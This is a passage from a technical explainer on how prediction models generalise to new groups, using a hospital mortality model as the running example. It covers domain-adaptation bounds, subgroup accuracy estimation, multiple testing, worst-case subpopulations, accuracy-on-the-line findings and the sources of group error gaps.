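For other measures of loss, *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) gives the corresponding rule that a group's average loss in a sample is at most the average over the worst-predicted cases that make up the same share of the sample. All such limits depend on not overestimating the group's size. If developers assume a share of 5% and the true share is 3%, an overall error of 2% limits the group's error to 67% rather than 40%. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that a guarantee for the assumed share still covers the small group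 combined with others, once their total share is large enough. However, the small group's error can be higher than the average for the combined group.

### A bound for a particular new group

For a group outside the training data, one needs a measure of how far it differs from the source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound of this kind. For a source distribution S, a new distribution T and any predictor h in a hypothesis class H,

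err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

The first term is the predictor's error in the source group, which developers can measure.

The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, compares the inputs of the two groups. For any two predictors in H, one can calculate how often they disagree about patients in the source group and how often in the new group, and take the difference. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of predictors in H. Some papers define it without the factor of two, and their version of the bound has no ½. Differences between the groups that can't affect the output of any predictor in H don't add to the divergence. For example, if the model has no access to patients' postcodes, a difference in postcodes alone adds nothing.

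The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single predictor in H achieves:

λ = min over h in H of [err_S(h) + err_T(h)]

A low λ means that some predictor works well in both groups. If the source error is 5%, the largest difference in disagreement is 4 percentage points and λ is 6%, then the error in the new group is at most 15%.

To prove the bound, let h* be the predictor that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a patient in the new group, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so err_T(h) is at most err_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in the new group. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source group plus half the divergence. Whenever they disagree about a source patient, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement in the source group is at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives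 the bound.

The divergence depends only on inputs, so developers can estimate it from unlabelled records. They train a classifier to tell source patients from new ones, and the better it separates them, the larger the estimated divergence. The estimate is only a lower limit, since a better classifier might exist, whereas the guarantee needs an upper limit. Finding the best linear classifier exactly takes too much computation in general.

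Sampling error is a further problem. With m unlabelled records from each group, a class of VC dimension d and a failure probability δ, the bound needs an extra term:

4 √[(2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

For the class of VC dimension 31, with δ = 0.05 and 10,000 records from each group, this term is about 0.99, so it alone allows an error of about 99%. With a million records from each group, it is still about 0.12.

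The bound has been more useful for comparing source groups than for predicting the size of the error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained linear models to judge whether Amazon reviews were favourable, using reviews of other products as source data and reviews of clothing as the new group. Products more distant from clothing gave higher errors, as the theory suggests. But for books and DVDs the estimated distance was well above one half, so the bound was useless for predicting the error.

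### Why λ needs outcomes from the new group

Nobody can measure λ without outcomes from the new group, because its definition includes err_T, the error in that group. Nor can anyone infer λ from the inputs, as the example of odd and even blood values shows. If all the new patients survived, the rule "everyone survives" is right in both groups and λ is 0. If they all died, no cut-off does well in both groups and λ is almost 1. The source records and the new patients' inputs are identical in the two cases, so no calculation on them can determine which value of λ is correct.

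Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge that estimating λ accurately takes labelled data from the new group, and that someone with enough of it would not need a predictor trained elsewhere. For the Amazon reviews, they treated λ as negligible because a word like "excellent" is praise whatever the product. That judgement about language is reasonable, but they did not derive it from the bound.

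λ could be large at the 21st hospital simply because it defines the outcome differently. If the source hospitals record deaths within 30 days of admission and the 21st records deaths within 30 days of discharge, the patients' inputs would look the same and the divergence would not change, but there might be no predictor that suits both definitions. A more flexible hypothesis class can lower λ because it contains more candidates for a shared good predictor, but it can also raise the divergence because it contains more pairs of predictors that might disagree.

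The bound is an upper limit on a predictor's error, so a high value is not evidence that the predictor will fail. A hospital that calculates a limit of 80% has learned very little about whether its predictor's error is high or low.

### Five assumptions the 21st hospital could make

In their impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues write that an expert in the field should be able to judge whether an assumption holds, and that the assumption should have a precise mathematical form and be strong enough to yield a guarantee. Their impression in 2010 was that very few of the assumptions in use met all three requirements. The table applies the first requirement to the 21st hospital.

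| Assumption | What follows | What would make it believable | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new group is a mixture of the source groups | The error is no higher than at the worst source hospital | The hospital is a new branch serving the same districts, with the same laboratory and admission rules | A death rate clearly outside the range of the 20 hospitals, or patients of a kind none of them admitted |
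| The density ratio is at most B, and equal inputs carry equal risk | The error is at most B times the source error | The source records include plenty of every kind of patient the hospital admits, measured in the same way | A ward full of patients who are rare in the source data, or a different death rate among patients with the same inputs |
| The new group is a random draw from the same population of groups | The error is below a stated limit at most new hospitals, though perhaps not at this one | Organisers chose the 20 by lot from a register that includes the 21st | The 20 are research centres that volunteered, and the 21st is a small rural hospital |
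| One good predictor is shared by all the groups | λ is low; a guarantee also needs similar inputs or random draws | A simple risk score already does well at the 20 hospitals and at several rural ones | Outcomes from the 21st showing that every predictor that suits the source hospitals does badly there |
| A stable causal mechanism produces the outcome | A predictor that uses the right causes gives correct risks at the new hospital too | The inputs measure known causes of death, and treatment is similar everywhere | An unrecorded cause that differs, such as a shortage of intensive-care beds |

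The mixture assumption is the easiest to check. In a mixture, the model's error is a weighted average of its errors at the source hospitals, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The death rate is also a weighted average, so it must fall within the range of the source hospitals' rates. If death rates at the 20 source hospitals run from 3% to 7% and the 21st hospital has a steady 11%, its patients are not a mixture of theirs. An administrator can check this without running the model.

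A bounded density ratio allows the new group to differ more from the source data. If every combination of input and outcome is at most B times as common in the new group as in the source data, the model's error rate is also at most B times as high. With B = 3, a model with a 2% error rate on the source data has an error rate of at most 6% on the new group. The formula for hidden groups is a special case, because a group that makes up a share a of the source data has a density ratio of at most 1/a. Someone who knows only the ratio for inputs must also assume covariate shift.

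According to *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012), the result may be meaningless when no predictor can get close to zero error. For example, some deaths can't be predicted from admission records. If these leave a source error of 5%, a ratio of 20 gives an error limit of 100%. Even a small ratio may not be enough for learning. Ben-David describes a worst case in which the ratio is at most 2, covariate shift holds, and a very simple class contains a perfect predictor for the new group. With inputs of 60 yes-or-no facts and ε and δ both at 0.05, every algorithm would still need about 960 million records.

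For images and long records, the density ratio between the new group and the source data may not be finite. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that in many high-dimensional problems the source data typically do not cover the new group. Methods based on multiaccuracy also depend on the density ratio, which must be close to a function in a family chosen beforehand.

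Random draws support a claim about the share of hospitals in a population that would see an acceptable error, rather than about any particular hospital. Even if that share is 95%, the 21st hospital may be among the other 5%, and its staff may have reason to think it is. The assumption concerns how the 20 hospitals came to supply data, so one can check it by asking who invited them and who declined. Some methods for prediction sets use the slightly weaker assumption that the groups are exchangeable.

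Even if one predictor works well for every group, training may not find it. Many predictors can fit the source hospitals equally well, and some will rely on a spurious correlation, as the bird classifier did with backgrounds. Dwork, Hu and Shao therefore assume both that a shared good predictor exists and that the source groups are drawn at random, so a predictor that does well on enough source groups probably does well on most others.

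The causal assumption appeals to doctors because it resembles how they explain their own expertise. Invariance methods try to use it by looking for relations that hold in every source group. But *Moment Alignment* (2025) describes explicit causal assumptions as often too restrictive and hard to verify, because some causes are unobserved. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime. If income and location affect reoffending and the data omit them, the same type of crime can carry different risks in different groups. Hospital data might similarly omit how long patients waited for an ambulance.

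Sometimes the staff can keep an assumption by narrowing the claim. If the 21st hospital has one ward that takes only transfers, and the source hospitals admitted nobody over 90, the staff could limit the claim to directly admitted patients aged 90 or under. The density ratio for those patients might then be small. The different laboratory would still affect every patient, so the hospital would have to convert its measurements before it could defend even the narrower claim.

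## Measuring accuracy group by group

Most of the assumptions the 21st hospital could make rely on results from groups with known outcomes. For example, if its staff regard it as a mixture of the source hospitals, they need to know the model's error at the source hospital where it performs worst. They can only estimate that error from a limited number of patients, and the hospital with the worst result may just be a small one where the model did badly by chance.

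### One group at a time

Suppose the model is right about 90 of 100 test patients at one source hospital. The textbook 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 84% to 96%. That formula works badly for small samples and high accuracies. If the model were right about all 60 patients from a small rural hospital, the interval would run from 100% to 100%.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true accuracy p that would put the observed accuracy p̂ within 1.96 standard errors:

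|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

Solving for p gives, with z = 1.96,

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 90 correct out of 100, the interval is about 83% to 94%. For 60 out of 60, it is 94% to 100%. For the nursing-home patients in the earlier example, with 60 correct out of 100, it is 50% to 69%, so the model may be no better than a coin toss for them.

Comparing two groups takes more data than describing one. To tell an accuracy of p₁ from an accuracy of p₂, each group needs about

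n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Telling 90% accuracy from 85% takes about 680 cases per group, telling 90% from 80% takes about 200, and telling 90% from 88% takes about 3,800.

With only 100 patients per group, the chance of detecting a true gap of five points is 19%. The measured gap would have to be about nine points to be statistically significant, so a hospital that did detect the gap would overestimate it. Extra data from the larger group has limited benefit. Even if the staff knew that group's accuracy was exactly 90%, they would need about 400 patients from the other group to detect the gap reliably.

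These numbers are counts of independent cases. If 680 records come from 170 patients with four admissions each, and the model's errors on the same patient have a correlation of 0.3, the records are worth about 360 independent ones. The numbers also include only relevant cases. To compare how often the model identifies patients who die, a hospital needs 680 deaths per group, which at a death rate of 5% means 13,600 patients in each group.

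### Many groups at once

Suppose the model's true accuracy is 90% at all 20 source hospitals, and the staff test each hospital against that figure at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. But this stricter test needs more data. With 20 comparisons, distinguishing 90% accuracy from 85% takes about 1,300 patients per group instead of 680.

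Intersections make this much worse. Two sexes, five age bands, five ethnic groups and three routes of admission make 150 combinations, or 431 groups if the staff also count broader ones, such as all women over 80. If none of these groups really differed, testing all 431 at the 5% level would produce about 22 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction would raise the requirement to about 1,900 patients per group, but a test set of 10,000 patients has an average of only 67 per combination.

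The lowest score is especially misleading. If a model is 90% accurate in each of the 150 combinations, and each has 67 patients, the lowest observed accuracy will typically be about 79%. Reporting only that score would make the model appear to fail in one group when it does not. One remedy is to pick out suspicious groups on one half of the data and measure their accuracy on the other half. Another option, for screening, is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the groups it flags.

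### Borrowing strength from other groups

Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting each group's own score and giving every group the overall average. A hierarchical model treats the groups' true accuracies as draws from one distribution, with mean m and standard deviation τ, and estimates both from all the groups together. For a group with n cases, the estimate is approximately

w × (observed accuracy) + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ² / (τ² + m(1 − m)/n)

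Suppose m is 90% and τ is 3 percentage points. If a hospital has 60 test patients and an observed accuracy of 80%, w is 0.375 and the estimate is 86%. With 1,000 patients and the same observed accuracy, w is 0.91 and the estimate is 81%. Averaged over many groups, these estimates are closer to the true accuracies than the observed ones are, because an extreme result from a small group is often partly luck.

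Estimates from a hierarchical model are misleading when a small group really is different. If the predictor's true accuracy at a hospital with 60 patients is 75%, the estimate will be about 84% on average. A rural hospital with its own laboratory could easily differ in this way. The developers can include such characteristics in the hierarchical model, so that it moves the estimate towards the average of similar hospitals, but this requires enough similar hospitals.

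The estimates also vary less than the true accuracies do. In the same example, with 60 patients per group and normally distributed accuracies, about one group in 20 has a true accuracy below 85%, but only about one in 300 has an estimate that low. The number of groups the model fails is therefore better calculated from the full range of plausible accuracies for each group than from the single estimates.

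For a hospital with no data, w is zero, so the estimate is the average of the others. The spread is then more informative than the average. With τ at 3 points, about 95% of hospitals would have an accuracy between 84% and 96%. That range applies to the 21st hospital only if it comes from the same distribution as the other 20, and 20 hospitals give only a rough estimate of τ.

### The worst group of a given size

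All these methods need a list of groups. Li and colleagues, in their work on worst-case subpopulations, replace the list with a set of attributes Z, such as age and ward, and a minimum share α. Let μ(Z) be the model's average loss among patients with attributes Z. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, μ(Z) is their error rate. The evaluation covers every subpopulation whose distribution of attributes Q could make up a share of at least α of the whole distribution P:

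P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, for some a ≥ α

The worst-case performance W_α is the highest average of μ(Z) over all such Q. To calculate it, one ranks patients by μ(Z) and averages over the top share α. Take a model with these error rates:

| Patients | Share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| From home, under 80 | 60% | 2% |
| From home, 80 or over | 25% | 4% |
| From nursing homes, under 80 | 10% | 10% |
| From nursing homes, 80 or over | 5% | 30% |
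| All | 100% | 4.7% |

For α = 5%, the worst group is the older nursing-home patients, and W_α is 30%. For α = 10%, the worst group also includes half of the younger nursing-home patients, and W_α is 20%. For α = 20%, W_α is 13.5%.

Checking one attribute at a time would have missed the 30% error rate, because the rate is 8.3% among all patients aged 80 or over and 16.7% among all nursing-home patients. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that predicts warfarin doses. Its errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across age or race alone.

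Li and colleagues define the certificate of robustness as the smallest share that keeps W_α within an acceptable limit, so a lower certificate is better. If the hospital accepts an error of 10%, the certificate in this example is about 32%, while the simple formula for hidden groups gives 47%.

In practice nobody observes μ(Z). The data show only whether the model was right about each patient, and averaging the worst of those results would just collect the errors. The estimator therefore uses a second model:

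1. Divide the test cases into several parts, and set one part aside. The first model must not have trained on any of them.
2. On the remaining parts, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from Z.
3. On those same parts, find the cut-off that separates the share α with the highest predicted loss.
4. On the part set aside, average the predicted loss over the worst share α.
5. Correct that figure by the average difference between actual and predicted loss among the patients above the cut-off.
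6. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

Suppose the second model predicts an error rate of 24% for the patients it flags, and the actual rate is 28%. The correction raises the estimate to 28%, so the result is roughly the observed error rate in a group that the second model picked out using other data. A poor second model therefore tends to make the estimate too low, because the patients it flags will have a lower error rate than the true worst group.

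Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n even if the second model improves somewhat more slowly. Their finite-sample bounds grow in proportion to 1/α, so claims about small groups need much more data. With 10,000 test patients and α = 5%, the worst group has only about 500 patients, so an error rate of 30% has a margin of error of at least four percentage points.

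They tried the method on two practical problems. On data from 4,788 warfarin patients, a simple linear model did about as well as three alternatives, both on average and in the worst 5%. But in that worst 5%, all four had much higher losses than average, up to six times as high.

The other problem was to choose a model that classifies land use in satellite images. Li and colleagues evaluated four models on images from 2002 to 2013 and then tested them on images from 2016 to 2018. The loss here is a score that also penalises confident mistakes.

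| Model | Earlier accuracy | Earlier loss | Later accuracy | Later loss | Later accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% |
| DenseNet, trained for invariance | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% |

The DenseNet trained for invariance had the lowest average loss on the earlier images. CLIP WiSE-FT, which builds on a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, did best in the worst-case evaluation and on the later images. This is encouraging evidence for the worst-case evaluation, but it comes from a single comparison of four models. A hospital can use the method to spot problems with a minority of patients who may become more common, but not with patients absent from the test data.

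### Accuracy on the line

Staff at the 21st hospital often have several models to choose from, and want to know whether the one that did best at the source hospitals will also do best at theirs. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied this question by plotting more than 3,000 trained models' accuracy on new cases from their training distribution against their accuracy on a different distribution. Both axes used the probit scale, which expresses an accuracy as a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

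The models often lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for at least 99% of the variation (an R² of 0.99) for several alternative test sets of everyday photographs, and 98% for satellite images from later years. Training for longer or on more data of the same kind moved models along the line.

A model on the line can still lose a lot of accuracy. If the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7, as in one of their simulations, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 91.9% for one model and from 84% to 76% for another. The models keep the same ranking, but working out the slope requires some knowledge of accuracy in the new group. Some methods estimate accuracy without outcomes, but *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares such methods, reports that they fail on groups defined by strong spurious correlations.

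The pattern was also weakest for the shifts that most resemble the 21st hospital's situation. For wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, R² was 0.88 among models that had first trained on other pictures and 0.54 among models trained from scratch. For tissue slides from a new hospital, the models' accuracies did not follow a clear line. Models with 95% accuracy at the source hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 95% at the new one.

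Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of when a line should appear. Two classes of cases form round clouds in a space of d dimensions, and linear classifiers separate them. In the new distribution, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor α and their width by a factor γ, and their centres also move in a random direction. The classifiers' accuracies then fall near a line of slope α/γ on the probit scale. Their deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost unrelated to the directions the classifiers use.

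The result depends on the direction being random, so the argument doesn't apply if the shift reverses something the models rely on, such as the background in the bird pictures. The result also depends on the shape of the clouds. When Miller and colleagues added noise to photographs, R² was 0.93 if the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs and 0.44 if the noise was uncorrelated.

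Many researchers took the lines as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, since such correlations should make some models better on source data and worse elsewhere. But there were already counterexamples. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) picked 1,000 photographs on which models' accuracy fell by nearly 20 points as their ordinary accuracy rose by 20. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation.

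Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found reversals without hand-picking cases. They took ten networks for the tissue slides and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within most networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the source hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together after a fixed number of passes, as an earlier study might have done. They also found some degree of inverse relation in four of five further datasets. In such cases, a hospital that picks the model with the highest source accuracy will pass over models that are more accurate at the new hospital.

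### Subsets on which better models do worse

Even when models' accuracies across a whole new group rise in a straight line with their accuracies on the source data, they can also fall within part of that group. Suppose three models are 80%, 85% and 90% accurate at the source hospitals, and 70%, 75% and 80% accurate on 1,000 patients at a new one. Their accuracies on 300 of those patients could still be 60%, 50% and 40%, if their accuracies on the other 700 were about 74%, 86% and 97%.

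Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote an algorithm, OODSelect, to search for such subsets. It works as follows:

1. Train many varied models on the source groups. Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 for each dataset.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on source cases kept out of training, and convert it to the probit scale.
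3. Run every model on every case from the new group, and record which predictions are correct.
4. Choose a subset size S, and give each new case a weight between 0 and 1.
5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between source accuracy and accuracy on the weighted cases as low as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight close to S.
6. Calculate the correlation again with models that played no part in choosing the subset.

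For the last step, they used 60% of the models to find subsets, 20% to choose among settings and 20% for the final result. They then compared each subset with two controls of the same size, a random selection of cases and the cases that models most often got wrong. The table gives the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, their threshold for a reversal.

| New group | Largest subset | Correlation in subset | Random cases | Most misclassified cases | Rank correlation in subset |
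|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
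| Wildlife, new camera | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

On the whole chest X-ray test set, models with higher source accuracy did better, with a correlation of 0.85. But on a subset of about three quarters of the images they tended to do worse, and on smaller subsets of up to 40,000 images the correlation was mostly below −0.9.

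Other rows of the table are weaker. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual ones cannot dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using it leaves their conclusions unchanged, but the rank correlation is positive for the sketches and for hospital 5 at the sizes in the table. For the wildlife and VLCS photographs, the correlation is almost as low for the most misclassified cases as for the selected ones, given standard errors of 0.15 to 0.18.

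In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the paper's authors, said the best average model could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. The correlations support a weaker claim, because a correlation of −0.46 across hundreds of models leaves room for many exceptions and doesn't show how much accuracy the models with better averages lose. A model with a better average might score 79% instead of 80% on three quarters of the patients but 80% instead of 60% on the rest, and most hospitals would still prefer it.

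### Are these subsets real groups?

An algorithm that can include or exclude each of 71,433 images could collect images that the better models got wrong by chance, and the resulting subset would be meaningless.

Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a subset with a negative correlation need not exist. The algorithm cannot change the models or their source accuracies, so it has to find cases on which models with higher source accuracy systematically do worse. It found only a small subset for the sketches, which suggests that it cannot always find many such cases. The reversal also persists in models that were not used in the selection, so luck in individual models cannot explain it. For the chest X-rays, it persisted in a weaker form even when those models had a different type of architecture.

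However, those tests hold out models rather than patients. All the models in a comparison were trained on the same source data and made predictions for the same images. The results show that good models get these particular images wrong, but not whether the next thousand patients will have similar images. Mislabelled images could also explain the results, because a good model that recognises the true condition is marked wrong on a mislabelled image, while a poor one may be marked right by accident.

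The comparison with the most misclassified cases is a weak control for such problems. In small subsets of these cases, the correlation is often exactly zero, probably because every model gets every case wrong, leaving no variation to measure. In larger sets of difficult chest X-rays, the correlation falls as low as −0.44. It reaches −0.98 in the selected subsets of the same size, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

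Salaudeen and colleagues also found that subsets of different sizes overlap more than chance would predict. This shows that the algorithm is consistent, which is expected because every run uses the same table of right and wrong predictions. Their evidence that the subsets have a medical meaning is weaker. The chest X-ray subset differs from the full test set in sex, race and some diagnoses. For instance, one category of disease around the lungs appears in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. The difference is real, but it would not help a doctor decide whether a particular patient belongs to the subset. For the photographs and sketches, they asked language models to describe what the selected images had in common. They call the descriptions, which included "extreme weather conditions" for the sketches, relatively inconsistent.

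In one version of their paper, Salaudeen and colleagues say that the positive correlation is often an artefact of combining different kinds of cases. They say only that it can be one in the abstract published at NeurIPS, and this weaker claim fits the evidence better.

In the study of collapsed lungs, the groups differed in whether patients had a chest drain, which anyone can check in a new patient. An OODSelect subset is only a list of images, and the algorithm needs the correct diagnoses to choose them. Staff at the 21st hospital could look for a recorded feature that is unusually common in the subset, collect data on new patients with and without that feature, and compare the model's accuracy in the two groups. To detect a difference between 90% and 85% accuracy, they would again need about 680 patients in each group.

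## Finding out why accuracy differs between groups

Suppose the model makes wrong predictions for 5% of patients admitted from home and 15% of those admitted from nursing homes. More records from nursing homes might close the gap, or they might make no difference because they lack the same information about these patients that the existing records lack. Since records cost money, it is worth looking for the cause first.

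### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error of the best possible prediction from the recorded inputs. If 20% of patients with the same recorded inputs die, the best prediction for them is survival, and it is wrong 20% of the time. Bias is the error that comes from a model form that can't express the best prediction, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation. Variance is the error that comes from which cases happen to be in the training data. Suppose 30% of the possible training samples would lead to a model that predicts death for these patients, and the rest would lead to one that predicts survival. The expected error for these patients is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%, and enough training data would remove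 the 18 points that come from variance.

(For squared error the parts simply add up. For yes-or-no predictions the exact formula puts weights on noise and variance, because a model that departs from a wrong typical prediction is right.)

The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. Training on more cases reduces variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only additional inputs reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model can have the same expected error in both only if it uses more information or predicts less accurately than it could for at least one group. Few hospitals would make predictions worse for patients from home to match those for patients from nursing homes.

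### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve shows how error changes with the amount of training data. To draw one for each group, developers keep some cases for testing, train on random subsets of the rest at several sizes, and average each group's test error over many repetitions. They then fit the curve

error = α n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training cases from the group. The first term shrinks as data accumulate and mostly reflects variance. The floor δ contains the noise and any bias that more data won't remove. Suppose that the curves for three groups, with β = ½, look like this:

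| Training cases from the group | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients from home | 7% | 6% | 5.5% | 5% |
| Patients of a rural hospital | 21% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| Patients from nursing homes | 17% | 16% | 15.5% | 15% |

With 500 cases from each group, predictions are inaccurate for both rural and nursing-home patients. More data would eventually make them as accurate for rural patients as for patients from home, but would barely improve them for nursing-home patients.

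The developers can test whether the 15% floor is bias or noise by training a more flexible model on the same inputs. Noise is the same for every model that uses those inputs, so if the floor drops to 8%, at least seven points of it were bias. If no model they try lowers it, the floor is probably noise, though a better model may exist. Direct estimates of noise are rough. Chen and colleagues used three methods on an income-prediction task and got upper limits on the noise for men of 4%, 19% and 29%.

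That task used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. A random forest missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 cases cut this gap by 40%, and judging from the fitted curves, unlimited data would still leave a gap of about four points. The false alarm rate was 11% for men and 3% for women, and the estimated gap with unlimited data was still eight points, so collecting more of the same records would not have reduced it.

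Chen and colleagues then looked for where the gap between women and men was widest. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. The gap may be wider among managers because the recorded inputs explain their pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories might help.

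The size of a group can be a poor guide to how accurate a model is for that group. One model predicted deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, of whom 71% were White and 3% were Hispanic, yet its error was lowest for Hispanic patients.

### How much a group's own data helps

A model also learns about a group from everyone else's records. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore proposed a scaling rule with two sample sizes, the group's own (n_g) and the total (n):

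group error ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

If the developers train a separate model for each group, τ is zero, because each model learns only from its own group's records. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model treats it as irrelevant, σ is zero.

Suppose both exponents are ½, and a group supplies 400 of 10,000 training cases. Its error is 12%, made up of 6% from the first term, 2% from the second and a floor of 4%. Quadrupling the group's data to 1,600 cases halves the first term to 3%. The total rises to 11,200 cases, which lowers the second term only to 1.9%, and the floor stays at 4%. The group's error therefore falls to 8.9%, a reduction of about a quarter. Quadrupling everyone else's data instead would have reduced it only to 11%.

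The exponent p is below one half for many tasks. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the rule to five datasets, p was close to 0.5 for simple photographs of animals and vehicles, but between 0.13 and 0.20 for skin lesions and below 0.08 for book reviews. Halving the first term takes 32 times as much data from the group when p is 0.2, and about 20,000 times as much when p is 0.07.

The rule also gives the best mix of training data for a fixed number of cases. If groups differ only in how common they are, each group's share of the data should be proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = ½, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training cases, even if the aim is to minimize overall error.

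However, the fitted values are too unstable to follow closely. Rolf and colleagues used pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews to choose the mix for a new training set of 40,000. Across ten pilots, the recommended share for one of the two genres ranged from almost nothing to 82%. The rule also assumes that extra data never hurts, but in the skin-lesion data it did. Of the 16,965 training images, 7,401 came from one study and were all benign. Leaving that study out raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

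Training on more of a group's data sometimes hardly changes how well a model does on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) continued training working models on 11 equal-sized datasets in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether this further training included only older patients or none. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the further training had left that source out. A group's size in the original data, the model's initial accuracy on it and its balance of outcomes did not consistently predict which groups would benefit from a larger share.

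Alloula and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from an input before it makes its prediction. If two groups with the same outcome have nearly the same representations, the model can apply what it learns from one to the other. They prove a version of this for when only the network's last layer changes. A hospital could check for such overlap before paying for more records. But the original training data included every group, so the results do not show that a model needs no data from a group such as the 21st hospital.

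### How training picks up a spurious correlation

A model can also fail in a new group because it relies on a spurious correlation, even if one of its inputs predicts the outcome perfectly. For example, suppose a classifier has two inputs, a laboratory score and the patient's ward. At every hospital, the score is positive for all patients who will die and negative for all who will survive. The ward is coded +2 for ward A and −2 for ward B. At the source hospitals, ward A takes most of the patients who later die. At the 21st hospital the letters are swapped, so ward B takes most of these patients.

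The classifier predicts death if 0.4 × laboratory score + 0.3 × ward is positive. The table shows the patients who die and are closest to the borderline. Survivors have the same values with the signs reversed.

| Patient who dies | Laboratory score | Ward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hospital, usual ward | 1 | +2 | 1.0 |
| Source hospital, other ward | 4 | −2 | 1.0 |
| 21st hospital, usual ward | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |

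The classifier is right about every source patient. At the 21st hospital, it is wrong about every patient in the usual ward whose laboratory score is between −1.5 and 1.5. A classifier that used only the laboratory score would have been right about every patient.

Training can still produce the two-input version, because many methods select the classifier with the widest margin. Among the classifiers that give every training patient a total of at least 1 on the correct side, this is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Using the laboratory score alone requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1, compared with 0.25 for the weights 0.4 and 0.3.

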